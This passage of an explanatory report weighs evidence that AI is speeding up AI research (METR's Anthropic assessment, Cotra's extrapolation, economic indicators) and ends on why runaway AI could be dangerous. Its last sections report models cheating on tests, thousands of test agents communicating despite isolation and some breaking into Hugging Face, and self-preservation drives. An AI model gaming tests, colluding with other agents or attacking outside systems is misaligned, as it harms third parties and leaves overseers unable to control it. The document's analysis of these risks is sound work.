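Every claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" has a more basic difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a benchmark score is a poor guide to the ability people care about. A model that scores zero on a test may still have some ability, and a model that scores 100% may not have mastered the subject. Indexes have the same problem. Doubling every ECI score would make no difference, because the new pace would still be the same multiple of the old one. But if each point above 150 stood for half as much real improvement as each point below it, a doubling in points per year once scores passed 150 would not be an acceleration. Nobody knows whether the scale is distorted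 in this way.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the cause comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

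The access went well beyond what outsiders usually get. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the material, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, headcount, the computing power used for training, staff surveys, and spending on running AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

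METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It limits the claim to well-specified tasks and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project shared these judgements, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreements within the team.

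The main public measurement behind this conclusion uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR did not expect a sharp acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for that, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposts in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

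### How the estimate depends on the models counted

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied how it did the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

METR's estimate depends on which companies are included. It falls from 1.9 with only Anthropic's models to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate how good they were, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the improvement since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other developers is misleading. The public ECI record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does suggest caution about applying 1.9 to the whole industry, since a company can double its own pace partly by catching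 up with others.

Another choice is whether to count unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent ones, called Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. In the technical documentation for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times without counting the newest internal models.

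The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the extra models also help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. thezvi notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The two patterns are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's score used to rise by one point a month. If it jumps six points and then rises at the old rate, it is 12 points higher after six months, the same gain as if the rate had doubled without a jump. After a year, the gain is 18 points with the jump and 24 with the doubled rate. In thezvi's view, the later models rule out the single jump.

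Three more models is still a small sample. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, as METR's tests have, so the newest scores are the least certain.

The models' dates also hint at the generation time, which Ord wanted governments to track. New internal models were finishing training every month or two. This interval is a generation time only if each model did much to help build the next, and the dates don't show whether it did.

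### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a share of the speedup, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace is really only 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution is about a quarter of the old pace.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. The most obvious is computing power, since training on more chips produces better models. Anthropic's use of chips grew, but METR says it is confident that this growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why progress did. Rodriguez goes through the other candidates in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in METR's view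 none explains why it has lasted so long.

The argument about duration is less convincing for breakthroughs than for hiring. Reasoning models were a breakthrough by human researchers, and by Epoch AI's figures they made progress two to three times as fast for well over a year. Another such breakthrough could do the same. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic attributed the upward bend in its scores to human research rather than to AI, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on the index.

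METR may have had good reasons to reject this explanation for the later months. It saw records of which researchers had contributed to which improvements, and estimates of the gains from better algorithms. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers can't tell whether or how METR ruled out another breakthrough.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though some researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, AI can roughly double the pace of a leading laboratory before it can do the key research alone. That would answer sceptics' common argument that AI can't be speeding up progress very much if it still needs supervision.

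### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and most of the detail about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that the public must now rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

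Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

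His reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company doing so may like investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed. But the finding also adds to the pressure on Anthropic to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that the whole industry should do so.

METR has interests too. It disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is a reason to trust it. But even an honest evaluator can misread complicated data. Other researchers usually find such mistakes by checking the evidence, which they can't do here.

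### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the September documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

The confidential version of the August statement was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with METR's account of the confidential version. According to that account, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more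 informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is many times smaller than the uncertainty, so it has no scientific importance, but 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary set of safety rules. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

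METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The measured speedup depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's own threshold uses the fastest sustained rate, so if the company had a faster stretch before AI was much help, the acceleration by that definition would be smaller than METR's figure.

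### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also measures automation directly, estimating in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so there is some doubt about the precise figures, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

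The share of research work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

OpenAI's figures show that people still often have to step in. The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, according to the security news site Help Net Security. Naam's main evidence, OpenAI's flat success rate on unassisted 15-minute tasks, also suggests that AI still depends on human help.

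Like Naam's figures, these numbers measure independence, not speed, so they are compatible with METR's finding. But the agents' need for help limits how far the process can go without people, since a researcher can supervise only so many at once.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Asking researchers seems the simplest way to measure how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

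METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks supports METR's doubts, because a 12-fold gain is possible only for someone who used to spend less than a twelfth of the working day on things AI can't speed up, such as meetings or waiting for experiments.

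METR had good reason to be wary, because its own earlier experiment had shown how wrong such impressions can be. In 2025 it had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 real tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Today's systems are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But people can still make the same misjudgement whenever AI makes work feel easier, because they notice the code they didn't have to write more than the time they spend checking it.

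METR (2026) tried to continue these experiments but reported in February that its results suffered from selection bias, partly because the programmers influenced which tasks went into the study. Someone who expects AI to save three days on a task has a good reason to keep that task out of an experiment that might forbid AI. The remaining tasks are then those where AI helps least, so the experiment underestimates the benefit. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, as well as data from public code. At the time, Anthropic's coding tool produced about 4% of the contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

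So the polls probably overstate AI's contribution and the experiments probably understate it. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing of the company's earlier staff survey. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk in question was very low.

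### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the boldest reading of METR's assessment, arguing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra is on METR's staff but didn't work on the assessment and saw only the public version.

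Cotra argues that for overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

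Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast therefore requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten times, which she likens to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

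The calculation is clear, but it magnifies any error in its starting point. The table below uses her method without the final adjustment for harder discoveries, and assumes that half of earlier progress came from better algorithms.

| Overall pace compared with before | Progress in algorithms compared with before | Speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
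| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so its assessment is consistent with a researcher speed-up of about 2.6 to 25 times. Cotra notes that her estimate of ten times is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement adds little support for her estimate, because people judge their own productivity badly.

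The step to superintelligence also assumes that the speed-up compounds, with better AI helping researchers build still better AI sooner. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Cotra herself gives the main reason to doubt it. Because discoveries get harder, she says, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further. Naam expects the increasing difficulty to outweigh the gains from better AI, since he thinks the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

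METR's finding counts against Naam's view that AI progress showed no acceleration yet, but doesn't refute it. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace once before levelling off, whereas the pace would keep rising if progress were compounding. Several signs suggest that AI's help is still growing fast. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads rose steeply between February and August, and staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as from Mythos 5. In the summary that uncutnews.ch reposts, METR also warns that it may be underestimating the acceleration if it gives too little weight to evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. But by Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help has to grow even to hold progress at a steady pace, so these signs don't yet show that progress is compounding.

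METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. This is the best support for Cotra's extrapolation, but METR is not confident in its finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted most of the analysis. thezvi, who also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, acknowledges that researchers may yet hit a bottleneck or that the estimates may be wrong.

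### Which findings separate the two positions

People who expect runaway AI progress soon and people who expect fast but steady progress would both have predicted much of this evidence, so only some of it should move a reader from one view towards the other.

| Finding | If a runaway is close | If progress stays steady | How far it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived | Expected | Expected after any important new method | Very little |
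| WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration | Slightly surprising | Expected if gains depend on targeted training | A little, towards steady progress |
| Staff report a 12-fold gain | Expected | Also likely, since people misjudge AI's help | Very little |
| AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work | Expected | Possible, if AI is a very good tool | Somewhat, towards a runaway |
| Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in computing power | Expected | Surprising, unless people made another breakthrough | The most, towards a runaway |

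The doubling of Anthropic's pace has the highest likelihood ratio of these findings because well-informed people, including METR's own staff, had not expected it. The ratio would be higher if METR could publish its reasons for attributing the doubling to AI, and lower if Anthropic turned out to have been catching up with its rivals.

The positions differ most in their predictions. If a runaway is close, Anthropic's pace should be well above twice the old rate by late 2027, without faster growth in computing power, and other leading developers should show the same change. If progress is steady, the pace should stay near its new level or fall back as the easy discoveries run out. METR's current tests may not show which is happening, because the best models already score so high on them.

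Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore look beyond benchmarks, which may not reflect how much AI helps in a real laboratory. They propose that companies and outside groups track a set of measures together, including:

- tests of how well AI does research tasks, with safety research and capabilities research scored separately
- randomised experiments that compare human researchers with AI
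- staff surveys of productivity gains
- how researchers divide their time
- the number of researchers a company employs
- how a company divides its computing power between uses
- the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour
- how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
- lists of what AI systems have permission to do
- reviews of how many errors human oversight missed
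- incidents in which AI subverts the people overseeing it

Several of these would help determine whether AI caused an acceleration. If progress sped up while a company hired few new researchers and spent a growing share of its budget on running AI, automation would explain the change better than hiring. METR saw data of this kind at Anthropic, but the public did not.

Other measures on the list concern oversight, and would matter even without runaway progress. Chan and colleagues would worry if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in AI's research work. Safety research might also speed up less than other AI research, because researchers can't easily tell whether safety is improving if a system hides its misbehaviour. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic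 dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Companies will not want to publish all of this, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the sensitive figures to governments or auditors in confidence. Governments could then release totals for the whole industry. That would protect commercial secrets and show whether an acceleration at one company was also happening elsewhere.

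## Signs of a singularity in economic data

METR's evidence comes from inside one company. If AI were changing the world as fast as a singularity implies, signs should also appear in public statistics on output, productivity and investment. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021; drafts circulated from 2015), by the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, identifies which signs to look for.

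### What an economic singularity would be

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI keep accelerating economic growth. He uses growth of 20% a year as a working threshold. At that rate an economy doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

Better computers don't guarantee an economic singularity, because people also need physical goods such as food, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms shift from labour to capital when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more that it makes up a growing share of their costs. Machines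 eventually do most of the work of making more machines, and the supply of workers stops limiting growth. If the elasticity is below 1, computing ends up as a tiny share of costs, and growth depends on whatever computers can't replace.

Nordhaus's 2017 draft uses aircraft to illustrate the difference. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the remaining pilot means that the supply of pilots no longer limits flying.

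He also ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but wages soar because the economy grows faster than that share shrinks.

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation even though innovation never speeds up. So an economic singularity doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

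### Nordhaus's six tests and the later data

Nordhaus derived six tests from this theory and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Two gave weakly positive results, and the others were negative or ambiguous. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Those results are now out of date. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of the six tests, along with other indicators, and grades the evidence from each as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong. The table compares his results with its July 2026 grades.

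| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked, because it is hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked, because the ratio might fall instead |
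| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Positive | Mild for computing equipment, strong for software and research |
| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked yet |

Nordhaus got his dates by extending the two positive trends. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches 80%, which would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the trend continued. Extending the trend in information capital since 1960 gave a date more than a century away.

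These dates are much weaker than the tests because they assume that trends from before today's AI will continue at the same pace, which is the point in dispute. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objects that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a model built on strong assumptions. The commenter still thinks that, based on economic arguments alone, the chance of a singularity by 2100 would be below 50%.

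Nordhaus dealt more thoroughly with the objection that statistics miss the benefits of technology. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that nobody had a good way to measure what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus replied in his 2015 draft that if free online tools helped airlines use their planes better, the measured productivity of airlines would rise. In the later draft, he checked industries outside information technology and found no broad acceleration. He estimated that leaving out the free services people enjoy at home had lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. His analysis covers the early internet, so someone would have to repeat it for AI.

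A "strong" grade in Stanford's column is less dramatic than it sounds. To grade an indicator, the lab simulates many futures in which it stays around its 2010 level, then checks where the actual figure falls among them. A figure in the top 5% counts as strong, and one in the next 15% counts as mild. If nothing unusual were happening, two or three of the lab's twelve indicators would still earn one of these grades by chance.

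By July 2026, six had done so, but three of those measure overlapping kinds of computing, software and research capital. The method is also designed to count old trends as evidence. Both indicators graded strong, capital's share of income and the share of capital held in software and research, were continuing their long-run rise. Nordhaus saw capital's share rising before 2015, so chatbots can't have started the rise. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, which would change most in a singularity, were close to their usual levels. The lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

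### What investors seem to expect

Productivity figures describe the past, but interest rates also depend on what people expect, so they might give earlier warning. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) bases a test on this idea, using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

If people expect AI to make them far richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, because an extra dollar will matter less to them once they are rich than it does today. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they won't be alive to spend the money. In either case lenders demand a higher return, so the test doesn't require knowing whether powerful AI would be good or bad.

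Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the effect might be. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, incomes grew by 2% a year, and a 1% rise in income made an extra dollar about 1% less valuable, the real interest rate on a 30-year loan would be about 3%. The table shows how that rate changes if everyone sees some chance of 30% annual growth in the loan's last ten years, or of extinction before the loan is due.

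| Chance that everyone gives the event | Rate if the event is explosive growth | Rate if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | No rate is high enough |

If investors were certain of explosive growth, the interest rate would almost quadruple, but a 20% chance of it adds less than one percentage point. The effect is so small because lenders care mostly about futures in which money will still be useful, which are the ones where nothing dramatic happens. Heavy government borrowing could easily move rates by as much as that 20% chance would. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a singularity, but poor evidence that they rule one out.

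In early 2023, Chow and colleagues reported that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds that protect investors against inflation. The lab graded this indicator neutral in its June 2026 edition and mild in July, while describing rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". The ten-year yield is a reasonable test of whether investors think a singularity is imminent, but it reveals little about their expectations for 2045. Rates also rise when companies borrow heavily to build data centres, whether or not anyone expects a singularity.

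The most obvious objection is that investors may be wrong, or that those who expect a singularity may have too little money to move the market. They could bet against long-term bonds, but they might go broke before other investors agreed with them. People who expect extinction have even less reason to make this bet, because they don't expect to survive to spend the winnings.

Other objections concern the theory. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that economic growth can take different forms. People who are twice as rich may not care much about a second car, but if AI had invented a treatment for ageing, they might value an extra dollar highly and so want to save more. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, because money can only help them in the futures they survive.

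Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite conclusion by considering what happens to wages. If AI takes over people's jobs and the income goes to households in proportion to their wealth, households will compete to be wealthy before it arrives. In his model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If he is right, ordinary interest rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such a change soon. His result depends on the assumption that wealth determines who gets the income from AI.

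Corporate spending suggests higher expectations than bond prices do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That would be extraordinary, but not a singularity, since other sectors could continue much as before. The spending also reflects what a few executives believe, and firms may invest partly because they are afraid of falling behind.

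### Wide adoption without a productivity boom

Many people now use AI at work, though surveys disagree about the trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page reports that one recent survey found a fall in the share of people using generative AI for work, while two others found continued growth towards 50%. American firms lead in adoption, but they expect to use little more AI than they already do. Across the firms surveyed in America, Britain, Germany and Australia, a net 4% expected to start using AI within three years, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

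Adoption figures count users, so a lawyer who checks one email with a chatbot may count the same as a company that has automated its accounts department. This is one reason adoption can be high while productivity growth stays normal.

Another reason is that AI-assisted output still has to be turned into a finished product. AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code, so if the company's engineers write as much themselves as before, it produces five times as much code in total. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. Somebody has to decide what to build, test it and fix it, and a firm that sells software must also persuade customers to switch. National statistics mostly record what customers buy, so a surge in code can have little effect on them.

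Jobs data are more suggestive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2% a year in the least exposed.

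Economists dispute the cause of the fall in junior hiring. A Danish study found similar patterns by age, but they were unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall to remote work. Even if AI is responsible, one would expect any technology that automates routine office work to cause a shortage of entry-level jobs.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed explanation of why the economy might not change suddenly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities improve fast.

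Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, customers start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Rapid progress in research doesn't remove the delays at the later stages. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came some forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular delays in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are costly and regulators want proof of safety. They also argue that developers learn much of what a product needs only by watching people use it, so the pace of deployment limits how fast developers can learn.

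In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it only occasionally, so it assisted with just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

This account allows for fast progress in capability, so a new benchmark record can't refute it, but fast diffusion could. If hospitals, banks and courts handed important decisions to unsupervised AI within two or three years of AI being able to make them, the predicted delays would not have occurred. The account would also be very hard to reconcile with a jump in productivity growth across many industries, from around 1% a year to 4% or 5%, or with firms that removed people from control and steadily beat competitors that kept them.

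None of this had happened by mid-2026, so the economic data fit the account well. But unless "slow" is tied to a date, the account's defenders could explain away almost any change, even a fast one. The comparison with electricity implies decades, so an economy-wide transformation by the mid-2030s would clearly contradict the account.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account is least convincing for AI research, even if it is right about hospitals. An AI laboratory can use its own model without finding a customer, waiting for a regulator or retraining a sceptical workforce. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI spread through that company's research in about a year.

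### How much quiet data can show

Runaway progress inside AI laboratories might barely show in national statistics at first. If the laboratories produced 0.1% of a country's output and doubled that output in a year, national growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. An unreleased model adds even less, because nobody has bought it yet.

Some economic tests are also far too slow to warn a government before an explosion lasting months. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) argues that electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive. If AI is different, the difference should show up in American capital data within about 13 years of large-scale use.

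Nordhaus expected plenty of warning before a singularity, and in his model capital's share of income does climb for decades before growth takes off. But he was modelling a gradual replacement of workers across the economy. If AI first became superhuman at AI research, a singularity could happen while most workers still had their jobs.

Normal productivity figures are therefore about equally likely whether or not a sudden intelligence explosion will happen inside a laboratory in the next few years. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, and against explosive growth that builds up through the economy as AI earns the money for more chips and then helps to make them.

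A Stanford lab has a particularly good indicator of that second process. The lab estimates what share of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making electronics without any human labour. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly.

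## Evidence that runaway AI would be a threat

A runaway would make AI very capable very quickly, which could lead to cheap medicine or to disaster. The speed would add to the danger only if something went wrong, because people would have less time to correct it. Anyone who calls a runaway a threat therefore needs a separate reason to expect that very capable AI would act against people's interests.

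### The argument from indifference

Runaway AI is usually considered a threat because it might pursue a goal that takes no account of people. Eden compares it to engineers who destroy an anthill to build a motorway, though they have nothing against ants. Hunters also wiped out the sea mink without intending to exterminate it. Eden's main example comes from Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined well-meaning programmers giving a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. In this scenario, it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

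The argument behind the example is that a system that plans well has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it either aim. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, money and computing power, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. If its goal includes nothing about people, the system will give way to them only when doing so helps it reach that goal. People can stop a weak system that behaves like this, but they may be unable to stop one that is far better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking.

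Giving an AI a benevolent goal doesn't remove the problem. Eden gives the example of an AI with the goal of doing what is best for humanity that concludes everyone should live on hallucinogenic drugs.

The indifference argument doesn't require machines to hate people. Critics of the film version usually deny that a machine would spontaneously develop such hatred, and they are probably right. The argument shares their premise that machines lack human emotions, but a machine without emotions would lack sympathy as well as malice. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, insist that "The machines are not waking up". That is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but a machine built to make paperclips wouldn't need to be conscious to be a threat.

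### Whether present systems are like that

A better objection is that nobody has built a machine like the paperclip system, which has one permanent goal and pursues it without limit. Eden himself notes that Steve Omohundro's well-known version of the argument, which holds that self-preservation is a basic drive, applies only to a restricted class of systems, such as those that improve themselves and maximise a fixed measure of success.

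Language models don't obviously belong to that class. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, and Riemer and Peter point out that the model doesn't hold the agent's goal. The software stores the goal and feeds it back to the model at every step, and the model does nothing without the loop and the prompt.

This explains where an agent's goal comes from, but not how the agent will pursue it. An agent can take its goal from a prompt and still pursue it in ways the prompt's writer would have forbidden. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a mild case in which models cheated on METR's tests despite recognising that this was contrary to users' intentions. METR found this by reading the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

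Cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing the Earth's resources, but in July 2026, AI agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

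Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and in less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face and reached private records. Many of the agents stopped running early the next day, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026).

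The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early explanation that the agents went to steal the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what individual agents wrote and did.

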